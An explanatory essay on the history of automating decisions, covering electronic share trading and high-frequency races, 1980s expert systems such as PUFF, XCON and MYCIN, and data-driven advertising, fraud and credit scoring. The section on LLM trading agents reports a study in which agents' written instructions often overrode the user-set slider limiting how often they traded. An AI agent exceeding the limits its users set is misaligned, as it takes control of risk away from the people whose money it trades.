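In the 1960s American stock exchanges, like airlines a decade earlier, were receiving more orders than clerks could process, and they too turned to computers. By the late 2000s computers were choosing the time, size and price of much of the trading in American shares. Exchanges record every trade and most offers to trade, so economists can measure what this automation did to prices without relying on the firms that built it. They can learn much less from market data about why firms wanted it.

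### From delivering orders to setting prices

In 1968 the Pacific Coast Stock Exchange built SCOREX, a system to execute odd lots, which are usually orders for fewer than 100 shares. Bill Lupien, an official there, had worried that the trading floor could not keep up. By the late 1970s all the regional exchanges traded electronically, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, a history of American share trading. These exchanges copied their prices from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), so their computers didn't have to work out what a share was worth.

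The NYSE automated trading more slowly. Each stock had a specialist, a trader on the floor who matched buyers with sellers and traded personally when either was missing. From 1976 a system called DOT sent small orders to the specialist electronically, and in 1984 its successor, SuperDOT, began accepting orders for up to 2,000 shares. These systems only delivered orders, and the specialist still pressed a button to complete each trade.

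People whose jobs were at risk could delay the automation of trades, whatever the stakes. The NYSE had the money to automate, since it spent more than $1 billion on technology between 1982 and 1995. But the brokers and specialists who worked on the floor also owned the exchange, and the SEC Historical Society writes that they favoured new technology only if it left existing arrangements alone. Lupien, who helped to link the NYSE with its rivals in 1978, recalled that the link could have completed trades automatically but the NYSE "didn't want to". In 1980 the NYSE's chairman gave a more flattering reason, the importance of human judgement.

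| Start | Step | What the computer did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Automatic execution of odd lots | Completed small trades at New York's price | Decided whether to trade, and handled larger orders |
| 1976 | Order routing at the NYSE | Delivered orders to the specialist | Set the price and completed the trade |
| 1980s | Program trading | Compared prices and sent out many orders at once | Chose the strategy and usually started the trade |
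| 1984 | Fully electronic derivatives exchanges | Matched buyers with sellers | Chose what to buy or sell, and at what price |
| Late 1990s | Execution algorithms | Chose the time, price, size and often the exchange for each part of a large order | Chose the share and the total amount |
| 2000s | High-frequency market making | Set and cancelled prices many times a second | Designed the strategy and set risk limits |

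Program trading means trading many shares as a group. In one common form, a computer compared the price of a stock index future with the prices of the shares in the index. The future is a contract whose value follows the whole market. If it was too cheap, the trader bought it and sold the shares. Time (1987) described how a few keystrokes could sell shares in 500 companies. Meanwhile, some new exchanges had no trading floor. Gorham (2011) lists Intex (October 1984) as the first fully electronic exchange for derivatives such as futures.

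Execution algorithms took over a more skilled job. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares might once have hired a broker to stand on the NYSE floor and quietly buy a few at a time, so as not to push up the price. An algorithm can do the same by splitting the order into, say, 150 purchases of 200 shares. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, write that this became easier and cheaper as trading went electronic, and that algorithms' share of American volume grew from almost nothing in the late 1990s to about a third.

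A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, earning the difference, called the spread. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), high-frequency trading firms, whose computers react in a tiny fraction of a second, had taken over market making on most exchanges by the late 2000s.

### How a stale quote loses money

Suppose a market maker's computer is offering to sell 1,000 shares in a British company at £10.00 each. The price of a stock index future jumps, which means the shares are now worth £10.01. The offer has become a stale quote, and until the market maker cancels it, anyone can buy the shares at a £10 profit. Traders call this sniping. The times below are invented, but the gap between the market maker's computer and the sniper's is typical.

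| Microseconds (millionths of a second) after the news arrives | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The market maker's computer and its rivals receive the new futures price |
| 40 | A rival's order to buy at £10.00 reaches the exchange |
| 47 | The market maker's cancellation arrives, 7 microseconds too late |
| about 250,000 | A person waiting for the news presses a button |

A person would take more than 5,000 times as long as the computer that lost, so the market maker could not employ people to cancel this quote. It could still employ them to decide how much to trade or when to stop for the day.

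Even a very fast market maker usually loses the race to cancel its quote before another firm snipes it. Suppose five equally fast firms compete, one to cancel and four to snipe. The market maker wins one race in five, so it loses £8 per race on average. It also gives up the £2 it could expect to make by sniping someone else's quote. A slow market maker loses the full £10 every time, but gives up no sniping profit because it would never win those races either. Offering the quote therefore costs either firm £10 per race, which it must recover from ordinary customers. If 50 of them trade between races, each has to pay 20p.

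This reasoning comes from a model by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They blame the races on the exchanges' rule, inherited from human trading, of handling orders one at a time in order of arrival. Under this rule, someone comes first even if everyone has the same equipment and receives the news at the same moment.

"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compares the prices of a stock index future in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When one price moved, the other briefly lagged behind. The typical opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition made traders faster but did not remove the profits, which the paper estimates at about $75 million a year for this pair alone.

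Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and fill them all at a single price. A firm that was a microsecond faster would then rarely gain anything, so firms would have to compete on price. A tenth of a second is still too short for a person to react, so market making would probably stay automated.

The short decision window in trading is therefore partly the traders' and exchanges' own creation. A human market maker can do business as long as everyone else is human too, whereas a missile's speed limits a ship's crew even if no other ship has a computer. Nasdaq, an electronic market with no trading floor, introduced automatic execution for small orders in 1984 and made it compulsory for market makers in 1988. The SEC Historical Society describes how day traders, nicknamed "SOES bandits" after the system, then began to profit from market makers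 who were slow to update their prices. Once these traders could trade automatically, market makers had a strong reason to automate their prices as well.

Speed explains the last step in the table much better than the earlier ones. People still handled most trades in the 1990s, and neither trading odd lots nor spreading a pension fund's purchase over a day required reacting within microseconds.

### What happened to trading costs

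Until 2003, NYSE clerks typed in the best available prices for each stock. They typed continuously from opening to close and, according to Hendershott and colleagues, were barely keeping up. On 29 January the exchange began to let software update these prices, a system it called autoquote. It started with six stocks, added more than 200 over the next two months and added the rest on 27 May.

The staggered start created a natural experiment, because Hendershott and colleagues could compare shares that already had autoquote with shares that did not yet have it on the same day. Their study, published in 2011, covered 1,082 shares over eight months. Autoquote gave trading algorithms faster information but did not itself trade. The number of electronic orders, cancellations and trade reports rose by about 50% in the most active fifth of shares.

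For the largest companies, the measured spread fell by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of 1%), or less than a quarter of a cent on a $46 share. The spread averaged about 5.3 basis points in the five years from 2001. The effective spread, which reflects the prices at which people traded, fell by 0.17 basis points. The main analysis showed no clear effect for smaller companies, perhaps because most of them got autoquote on the same day, which left little to compare. The firms and traders offering the quotes earned more per trade despite the narrower spreads, because they lost much less to better-informed traders.

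This is good evidence that algorithms made it cheaper to trade shares in large companies, but it does not show why firms bought the algorithms. The higher earnings suggest a motive, although firms may not have expected them.

The exchange's choice of shares is more direct evidence of its motive. It started mainly with large, heavily traded shares because it expected them to benefit most, and people at the NYSE told the researchers that it also favoured shares whose specialists were receptive to new technology. If caution had been its priority, it would probably have started with shares that few people traded. But autoquote only displayed prices from orders that traders had already placed, and specialists could still post their own prices, so the exchange may have seen little danger whichever shares came first.

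Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured stale-quote races directly. Ordinary market data include the winner's trade but not the losers' failed attempts to buy or cancel. They therefore obtained all the messages, about 2.2 billion, that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange for shares in 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel the same quote at almost the same time and at least one failed.

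Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, averaged 537 races a day. If orders had arrived at random, two or more would have come close enough together to count as a race only about four times a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up less than a twentieth of a second of each share's trading day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume. Snipers won about 90% of races, and six firms won 82%.

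The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in total in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The global figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London's. They calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that algorithms narrowed spreads, because automation can make trading cheaper overall even if races keep it more expensive than it would be without them.

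Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) separate these two effects in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*. They trained a model on 2009 data in which Nasdaq had identified the high-frequency traders, then used it to estimate high-frequency trading in 8,314 American shares from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in high-frequency trading that supplied quotes went with 28% lower spreads, while the same increase in trading that took other people's quotes went with 38% higher spreads. They warn against reading these figures as precise causal effects, because market conditions also affect where fast traders choose to trade.

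Even very detailed market data can omit races between trading firms. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange CME, notes that the exchange's public data do not include failed attempts, so a researcher could see two trades a few microseconds apart but could not tell whether the firms were racing.

### Small orders and large exposures

Trading seems to fit well with the idea that low-stakes decisions were automated first. The average race to trade first is worth £2, a firm soon knows whether it made or lost money, and it can usually sell what it has just bought. Exchanges also limited early automation to small orders. The Pacific exchange began with odd lots, Nasdaq's automatic system handled fewer than 1,000 shares at a time, and in 2003 the NYSE's automatic execution service still accepted no more than 1,099.

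These limits have other good explanations. Small orders are numerous, so automating them saves a lot of clerical work. They are also easier to specify, because a computer can complete them at the current price. An order for 30,000 shares may move the price, so the buyer needs a plan for splitting it up. Algorithms later took over that job, but orders that are harder to specify are usually also larger, so it is difficult to separate ease of specification from low stakes as an explanation.

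A limit on each order also does little to limit the total. In 1986 The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers show a fast trigger in 'program trading'* reported that program trades usually required at least $10 million. Spread over 500 companies, $10 million is $20,000 each, or 500 shares at $40. Each order would be well under SuperDOT's limit of 2,000 shares. WatersTechnology's *Trading Technology At The Crossroads* reports that many firms used SuperDOT to send such groups of orders. A trader who bought or sold futures at the same time offset much of the risk, but only if both halves of the trade went through.

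Some programs covered much larger sums. Portfolio insurance used futures to limit a fund's losses when share prices fell. In September 1986, a year before the 1987 crash, the Los Angeles Times' *New ‘Program’ Trading Alters Face of Market* reported that the strategy covered pension funds with $30 billion in assets.

Exchanges can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices, but they seldom do, partly because the other party may already have sold the shares to someone else. A firm that buys shares by mistake therefore usually has to sell them again, which can cost far more if the mistake has been repeated many times. Suppose a program buys £5,000 of shares by mistake. If selling them costs 0.1% of their value, the firm loses £5. If the program repeats the mistake until it has made 100,000 such purchases, the firm holds £500 million of shares, and selling them might push the price down by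 2%, at a cost of £10 million.

People also can't stop a fast program immediately. If it sends 1,000 orders a second, another 250 go out in the quarter-second it takes a supervisor who has already noticed the problem to reach for the stop button. In 2012 a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, which Knight had commissioned, had warned about electronic traders with inadequate real-time risk controls.

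Trading results arrive quickly, but as with airline seats, the useful feedback comes from large numbers of decisions. Aquilina and colleagues found that in about 20% of races, the winner had lost money one second later. They also quote the head of Virtu, a high-frequency trading firm, as saying that 51% to 52% of its trades were profitable. A single loss is therefore almost no evidence of whether the program made a good decision. After 10,000 independent trades, a 51% success rate would only just be distinguishable from chance.

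Low stakes help to explain why exchanges began with small orders and why firms tolerate a program that is wrong almost half the time, but not why firms automated trading. The volume of orders gave exchanges a reason to start, lower costs gave investors a reason to replace floor brokers, and market makers had little choice once their rivals were faster. Throughout, people kept control of strategy and total risk, where the stakes were highest, as they should under the stakes-first principle. But these decisions were also less frequent, left more time to think and were harder to write down as rules, which could also explain why people kept them.

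### AI agents that don't need to be fast

AI agents have begun trading too, although they are much too slow for microsecond races. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied two systems that their own company built. One was a 21-day tournament in February and March 2026, in which users put real money into 3,505 accounts. About every five minutes, an agent decided whether to buy, sell or hold 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes. Users set limits on risk, trade size and frequency with sliders and could add written instructions. Only 16% of the accounts that traded made a profit, though the tournament charged a deliberately high fee of 2.3% per trade.

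In the second system, agents mostly traded pretend money at real prices. In the four days to 15 August 2026, they made a profit on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange. Other live tests have had better results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents could trade profitably and often did better than holding an investment, although no AI model was consistently the best.

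People still nominally set the strategy and the risk limits, as they do in high-frequency trading, and those settings mattered a great deal. In the second system, agents typically took positions five times as large as the money behind them, whether prices were calm or volatile. One combination of settings accounted for about 11% of positions but 62% of those the system forcibly closed because losses had grown too large. How firmly the limits held depended on the software. The first system enforced its sliders even when the written instructions called for more trading. In the second, Barton and colleagues found that written instructions often overrode the slider for how often to trade.

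Neither speed nor a proven record of profit can explain why people handed these decisions to agents. Low stakes could explain it where the money was pretend, but users of the first system risked their own money. The study did not survey them about their reasons, and in a tournament for joke currencies some may have been gambling.

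## Expert systems of the 1980s in follow-up surveys

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and companies built expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. They tried to automate decisions such as which antibiotic to prescribe or whether to accept an unusual card payment. These decisions were harder to put into words than a trading firm's rules for when a computer should cancel a quote. One researcher later telephoned companies to find out which of these expert systems had lasted.

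### One rule from a lung laboratory

An expert system consists mainly of a list of if-then rules and an inference engine. Programmers write the rules after interviewing specialists and showing them the program's mistakes on real cases. The inference engine works out which rules apply and chains them, so that one rule's conclusion can meet another's condition.

PUFF interpreted breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983), in *PUFF*, print one of its rules. In simpler words, it is:

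There is some evidence (0.5, where 1 is certain) that the airways are moderately obstructed if the flow in the middle of a breath is 35–45% of normal and the total air breathed out is above 80% of normal, or if the flow is 25–35% and the total is below 80%.

A 69-year-old woman who took the test in 1980 had a flow of 39% and a total of 86%, so the first half of the rule applied to her. Other rules dealt with her other measurements, and PUFF's report listed the obstruction as moderately severe. PUFF's original version worked backwards from the diagnosis it had to make. It found the rules that could settle the diagnosis, then looked for the measurements or further rules those rules required.

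The hospital's doctors had already tried to write a step-by-step procedure for reading these tests and found it difficult, but stating one rule at a time was easier. How fully people can specify a decision therefore depends partly on their tools.

### Three systems in daily use

PUFF went into service in 1979 and handled about ten patients a day. A physician checked every report, changed it if necessary and signed it. About 85% of reports needed no changes, and most of the others needed only an added sentence comparing the results with an earlier visit, a comparison PUFF couldn't make. The 85% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because doctors who had stopped reading the reports would also have left most of them unchanged. But in a test on 144 new cases, PUFF closely agreed with an outside physician on 89% of diagnoses, and that physician agreed with the hospital's own expert on 92%. The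 reports were probably good enough to sign even if some doctors checked them carelessly.

XCON, originally called R1, configured VAX computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers could choose from about 400 components, so someone had to add any missing parts and work out where everything went. McDermott (1981) recalls in *The Formative Years* that Digital had tried to automate this with ordinary programs and failed. In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details that human configurers didn't normally work out. Digital began using XCON in place of the human configurers in January 1980.

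Middlesex University's course page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and reached an accuracy of 95–98%. At that accuracy, 80,000 orders would include 1,600 to 4,000 mistakes. Technicians would probably have found many of them when they tried to assemble the computers.

In McDermott's account of XCON, the team started with Digital's VAX computers, although the company had a bigger configuration problem with an older line, the PDP-11. The PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them, and McDermott thought Digital would probably not have adopted XCON if the team had started there. Since a wrong PDP-11 order would presumably have done about as much harm as a wrong VAX order, the project's success depended on choosing a decision that was easier to specify rather than one with lower stakes.

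American Express's computers already approved most card charges without help. Employees called authorisers dealt with the rest, such as unusually large charges or those of cardholders who had not yet paid a bill. From 1988 the Authorizer's Assistant looked up the cardholder's history, suggested polite questions to ask by telephone and recommended whether to approve the charge. Kingston (1989) reports in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that in tests it handled 96.5% of charges correctly, compared with 85% for the authorisers, but doesn't explain how the testers decided which answers were correct. The system lacked common sense and couldn't make allowances for a cardholder whose wife had just had a premature baby.

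| System | Who had the final word | How a mistake would usually come to light | Reported savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | The physician who signed the report | The physician's check | Physicians' time |
| XCON | XCON | Assembly of the computer | About $25 million a year |
| Authorizer's Assistant | An authoriser, at least at first | An unpaid bill or a cardholder's complaint | Tens of millions of dollars |

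The XCON figure comes from the Middlesex course page. The American Express figure comes from Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, which reported in the early 1990s that the system did the work of 700 authorisers. That could mean the computer had begun to decide alone, or that it helped each authoriser get through more charges. Both savings figures are second-hand and probably originated with the companies.

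### Why MYCIN never treated a patient

MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. It eventually contained about 450 rules. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each chose a treatment based on the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the choices without knowing who had made them or that one came from a computer.

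The specialist evaluators rated 65% of MYCIN's choices as acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for Stanford's five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, while two of the five faculty members each failed once. But MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80. This is decent evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the faculty specialists, although ten cases are too few to show that it was better. MYCIN was also given tidy case summaries, so the test couldn't show how well it would work in a busy hospital.

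MYCIN's builders stopped developing it in 1978 without trying it on the wards. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they explain that they expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons". A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that were already on another Stanford computer. This could take 30 minutes to an hour when many people were using MYCIN's computer, which was a problem because meningitis can kill within a day. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

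Two of the project's infection specialists were also leaving Stanford, funding for more medical rules was hard to get, and a computer able to run MYCIN was too expensive for most hospitals. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders also cite professional pride and legal liability as obstacles, since a doctor who followed advice without understanding the alternatives might be negligent.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) observed that rule-based systems had succeeded almost entirely outside medicine. They attributed this partly to the stakes, arguing that people can tolerate a missed fault in a telephone network more readily than a wrong diagnosis in a seriously ill patient. But they also argued that the successful systems covered narrow subjects. Internal medicine is so broad that specialists could hardly put it into rules, and each new rule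 may interfere with the old ones. Liability partly supports the stakes explanation, because a doctor has more to fear from a lawsuit when a mistake can kill a patient.

Two systems related to MYCIN suggest that typing and slow computers, which have nothing to do with stakes, mattered a great deal. One of them, PUFF, used MYCIN's inference engine with rules about lungs instead of infections. It took its measurements from the laboratory's computer, so the doctor didn't have to type anything before reading the report. However, a mistake in a lung report is usually less urgent than one in treating meningitis, so this comparison alone can't rule out stakes as an explanation.

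The other relative, ONCOCIN, is more informative because it advised on chemotherapy, where a wrong dose can also kill. Some of the same researchers designed it to avoid MYCIN's practical problems. It replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in at each visit with five to seven minutes at a terminal, and they could accept or change its recommendation. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. High stakes had not kept them from using a computer's advice when it fitted into their work. But ONCOCIN also had the advantage that written treatment plans already supplied many of its rules.

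Some companies also wanted expert systems in dangerous places. Kingston describes ESCORT, which BP was installing at a chemical plant in Scotland in 1989 to show operators which alarms indicated a real fault. In such plants an alarm might sound every three or four minutes, and about 80% were false or came from a fault somewhere else. The number of alarms gave BP a reason to want help, but operators still decided what to do.

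### How many systems lasted five years

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial expert systems in a catalogue compiled in 1987, and collected detailed information about each. About a third continued to thrive over the five years to 1992, while companies abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse. If the losses came at a steady rate, companies gave up about one in five of the remaining systems each year.

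Gill found that many of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic targets. Their main problems were with management. Some users didn't accept the systems, developers left, companies struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, and priorities changed. MYCIN had similar problems when its specialists left and its builders became more interested in other research.

In most commercial systems, a mistake would have led to financial losses rather than deaths. Low stakes evidently didn't guarantee that a company would keep using a system. But this tests the stakes-first principle only indirectly, because the principle is about where to start rather than what will last. Gill's reasons may also overlap with stakes, since users are more likely to resist a system if they will be blamed for a serious mistake. People explaining an abandoned project over the telephone may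 find it easier to mention a reorganisation than to admit that the project was a bad idea.

Without a comparison group of other programs from the same years, the survival rate also can't show whether expert systems were unusually short-lived. Companies abandon ordinary software too, and some expert systems must have become useless because the product they dealt with went off the market.

### Paying for upkeep

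An expert system's rules need constant updating when the world they describe keeps changing. Within five years after work on MYCIN ended, new antibiotics had made its advice badly out of date. XCON grew from 250 rules to about 750 between April and September 1979, because special cases required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Aikins and colleagues found that changing one of PUFF's rules sometimes affected others unexpectedly.

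Upkeep is part of the yearly cost *F* in the adoption rule introduced earlier, so it is easier to justify when a system makes many decisions. In *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez, 2001), the president of the company that built the system says that only five people maintained it. An American Express director told Hernandez that the original rules were still in use after 13 years, alongside newer technologies such as learned fraud models. By then the core system had more than 3,000 rules.

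A system also needed someone with the power to pay for it. McDermott describes how Dennis O'Connor, who represented Digital's manufacturing side, became XCON's main sponsor and set up a committee to oversee it. American Express tried another expert system before the Authorizer's Assistant. According to Dr. Dobb's, that project was too broad and poorly defined, and the company abandoned it amid internal politics and complaints that the supplier had promised too much. Nothing in this account suggests that the company gave up because mistakes would have been too serious.

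Davenport and Harris give a broader explanation in *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2005). Companies found it harder than expected to extract specialists' knowledge and keep it up to date. Many managers instead used decision-support tools, which helped them analyse data but left them to make the decision and then carry it out in a separate program. These tools also needed skilled users. Davenport and Harris argue that automated decisions spread once companies built them into their normal workflow, as airlines did with ticket prices.

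This explanation fits PUFF, ONCOCIN and the Authorizer's Assistant, all of which people used as part of a job they were already doing. It is less useful for prediction, because a company can often redesign the work around a machine it badly wants. For instance, Stanford's researchers considered connecting MYCIN to the laboratory computers but decided it wasn't worth the expense for a research program.

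### Successes in print and successes kept secret

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, which drew on published reports, gives a more favorable picture than Gill's survey. It found records of 440 systems in use. Mingers and Adlam (1989) also searched the literature but found few reports of systems in actual use. The later survey covered four more years, and the two may have had different standards for what counted as working. Neither can give a success rate, because published reports, like the prize-winning papers from American Airlines and UPS, tend to leave out failures.

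d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, who surveyed British companies for a government research programme, found that the working systems were relatively simple. They urged companies to use them as a stepping stone to "really significant applications". This resembles the stakes-first principle, although a simple system is also easier to specify and cheaper to maintain.

Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction. The president of the company that built the Authorizer's Assistant told Hernandez that customers often refused to let the company announce successful systems because they didn't want competitors to copy them. He had a commercial interest in suggesting there were many hidden successes, but the motive he described is plausible. A profitable system that its owner kept secret would have been missing from both Gill's catalogue and the surveys of published papers.

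Even a complete catalogue would have listed only systems that someone had built. It could show which ones lasted, but not which decisions companies had considered automating and then left to people because the stakes were too high.

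## Advertising, fraud and credit in outcome data

Programmers had to get an expert system's rules from specialists, one interview at a time. Machine-learning programs instead find patterns in records of past cases and their outcomes. If automation depended on good records, the first decisions to be automated should have been those with many recorded outcomes, even where mistakes did serious harm.

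### Delay, coverage and noise

Outcome feedback can arrive late or be missing for some decisions. It can also mislead, because a sound decision sometimes turns out badly. The delays in this table are approximate.

| Decision | Delay | Decisions with a known result | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which advert to show | Seconds to days | Adverts someone saw | A click may not lead to a sale |
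| Whether an email is spam | Minutes to days | Mostly emails that reach the inbox | People report newsletters they signed up for |
| Whether to approve a card payment | Days to weeks | Mostly approved payments | Cardholders overlook some fraud |
| Whether to lend | One to three years or more | Loans the lender made | A careful borrower can lose a job |
| Whether to release a defendant before trial | Weeks to months | Defendants the judge released | Police don't solve every crime |
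| Whom to hire | Months to years | People the employer hired | Managers' ratings are subjective |

### An advert chosen while the page loads

Online advertising has the best feedback of these. Many websites sell space by real-time bidding, which emerged in 2009 and became popular from 2011, according to *Bidding Machine* (2018). When someone opens a news page with an empty banner, this happens:

1. The publisher's software starts an auction and sends bidders details of the page, the banner and the visitor.
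2. Each advertiser's bidding program predicts the chance that this visitor will click on its advert.
3. The program multiplies that chance by what a click is worth to the advertiser, and bids.
4. The highest bidder's advert appears, typically about a tenth of a second after the auction began.

The bid in the third step is:

**bid = predicted chance of a click × value of a click**

*A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024), which applies the same formula to sales, explains that this is the right bid for a single second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A higher bid risks paying more than the space is worth, and a lower one risks missing a bargain. If winners pay their own bids, the program must also estimate what its rivals will offer. These figures are invented:

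| Advertiser | Predicted chance of a click | Value of a click | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurer | 0.05% | $12.00 | 0.60 cents |
| Pizza chain | 0.90% | $0.50 | 0.45 cents |
| Shoe shop | 0.40% | $1.00 | 0.40 cents |

The insurer wins and pays 0.45 cents. If the visitor's real chance of clicking was half the prediction, the space was worth 0.30 cents and the mistake cost the insurer 0.15 cents.

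Google also uses click predictions to choose the adverts beside its search results. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the model it was using, which made many billions of predictions a day and learned from the results. If the model predicts a 2% chance of a click and nobody clicks, it slightly lowers the weights it gives to the features of that search and advert. If somebody clicks, it raises them, with a basic correction 49 times as large because the prediction was off by 98 percentage points instead of 2.

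Even with billions of training examples, half the distinct features in some of Google's models occurred only once. McMahan and colleagues adjusted the model to learn faster about features that had seldom appeared. This cut its ranking error (how often it puts an advert nobody clicked above one that somebody clicked) by 11.2%, when the team normally considered a 1% improvement large. The paper also mentions ideas that didn't help, which there was little reason to include in the prize-winning airline papers. McMahan's paper is good evidence of what plentiful feedback makes possible, but it doesn't explain why Google wanted a machine to choose adverts.

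Advertisers worldwide bought 51.7% of their online display adverts, by spending, automatically in 2014. EMARKETER's *Programmatic is driving growth in worldwide display ad spending* (2025) forecast that the share would reach 90.0% in 2026. These figures overstate the role of auctions. Wurmser (2026), in *Programmatic Advertising Forecast and Trends H1 2026*, expects automated buying in the United States to pass $200 billion this year, mostly through direct deals between buyers and sellers. Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2028 more than 70% of all advertising spending will go through self-serve platforms where AI materially influences what advertisers buy and pay.

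### Three hours or five years

Fast feedback lets a company compare two models almost immediately. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which people click on the adverts each model picks, the company needs about this many adverts per model:

**7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

This gives it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A lender can use the same formula for defaults. In the table, the old lending model's default rate is the average share of loans that defaulted within three years in a large sample of American new-car loans, from Khoei's *When Models Fail* (2025). The other figures are invented, and each new model improves on the old one by 5%.

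| | Adverts | Car loans |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.00% get a click | 4.70% default |
| New model | 1.05% get a click | 4.465% default |
| Cases needed per model | about 640,000 | about 124,000 |
| Cases available | 10 million a day | 10,000 a month |
| Time to collect the cases for both models | 3 hours | 25 months |
| Wait for the last result | minutes | 36 months |

The lender needs fewer cases because defaults are more common than clicks, but it waits five years for an answer that the advertising company could have by lunchtime. (A sensible company would test for several days, since people may click differently at night.)

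A lender that checks defaults too early can draw the wrong conclusion. Only 1.2% of Khoei's loans had defaulted after a year, about a quarter of the three-year total. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) give a real example from a large American car lender that automated its underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms) in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about two million applications to the machine or to its human underwriters, resulting in 140,000 loans.

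The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable and 6.8% less likely to default than those underwritten by humans. The gap was widest for loans just below 125% of the car's value, where the lender's stricter rules began. Human underwriters approved more risky borrowers there, perhaps to win business. The machine had no clear advantage on these loans after 12 or 18 months, but after 36 months its loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default, so a review after one year would have missed its largest advantage.

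The lender assigned applications at random, which makes this unusually strong evidence about performance. It is also one case in which a lender did not give the machine the smallest or safest applications first.

### Spam and stolen cards

Email providers learn from users who report spam. Early filters mostly relied on blocked senders and suspicious words, and filters that learned from users' own mail became popular from about 2002. The feedback from users is lopsided, because people notice spam in their inbox but seldom search the spam folder for a missing email. The email is usually there if they look, though, so a filtering mistake is easy to reverse. The volume of email is also enormous. Low stakes, high volume and user feedback are all reasons to expect spam filtering to be automated early.

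Card fraud is a better test of whether the data came first. Falcon, a fraud-detection system that HNC Software launched in 1992, used a neural network to score payments as they happened. No single bank had seen enough fraud to train it as well as several banks could together. According to Machine Learning Times, a small group of banks, alarmed by rising fraud, pooled their records. The data were therefore plentiful partly because banks wanted the system. *Fraud Prevention*, published by FICO, which now owns Falcon, reports that more than 10,000 institutions contribute data.

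American Express had also automated most of its approvals before Falcon existed, and it used specialists' rules for many of the difficult ones. Feedback made better fraud models possible, but card companies had started automating approvals without them. Falcon's scores did not always replace people. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* says the scores were developed partly to help analysts act on the most suspicious transactions.

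### Credit scores before clicks

Lenders adopted statistical scores decades before online advertising existed, even though they got feedback much more slowly than online advertisers do. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) traces the scores to large shops and finance companies in the late 1950s. Early versions didn't need a computer, since a clerk could add up an applicant's points. By the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks and card issuers used them, and in the 1990s they spread to mortgages, though people still judged multimillion-dollar business loans.

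Low stakes for the lender could explain this order, because a shop loses much less on an unpaid sofa than a bank does on a failed factory. Small loans are also more numerous, so they give a model more defaults to learn from. The Board quotes a traditional rule of thumb that a model needs at least 1,500 past defaults. At a default rate of 4.7%, a lender gets them from about 32,000 loans. A bank that makes 200 large business loans a year, with 1% defaulting, would need 750 years. The Board adds that large loans are too individual for a standard system, and that a scoring model is expensive to build but costs little more to use on a few million applications than on a few hundred. Feedback, specifiability and cost therefore predict the same order as low stakes.

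Scoring also helped create the volume. The Board argues that mass credit-card lending, with its very large numbers of small loans, could not have developed without a cheap way to assess borrowers.

A decision on even a small loan can have high stakes for the applicant. With a mortgage, a family can lose the chance to buy a house if the lender refuses, or lose their savings if it approves a loan they can't afford. Yet by 2002 automated systems handled about two-thirds of American home mortgages, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, released the first statistical system, Loan Prospector, in 1995. ALTA's *Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector® Celebrates 20 Million Loans* (2002) explains that the system compared each application with the history of similar loans and returned a decision within minutes.

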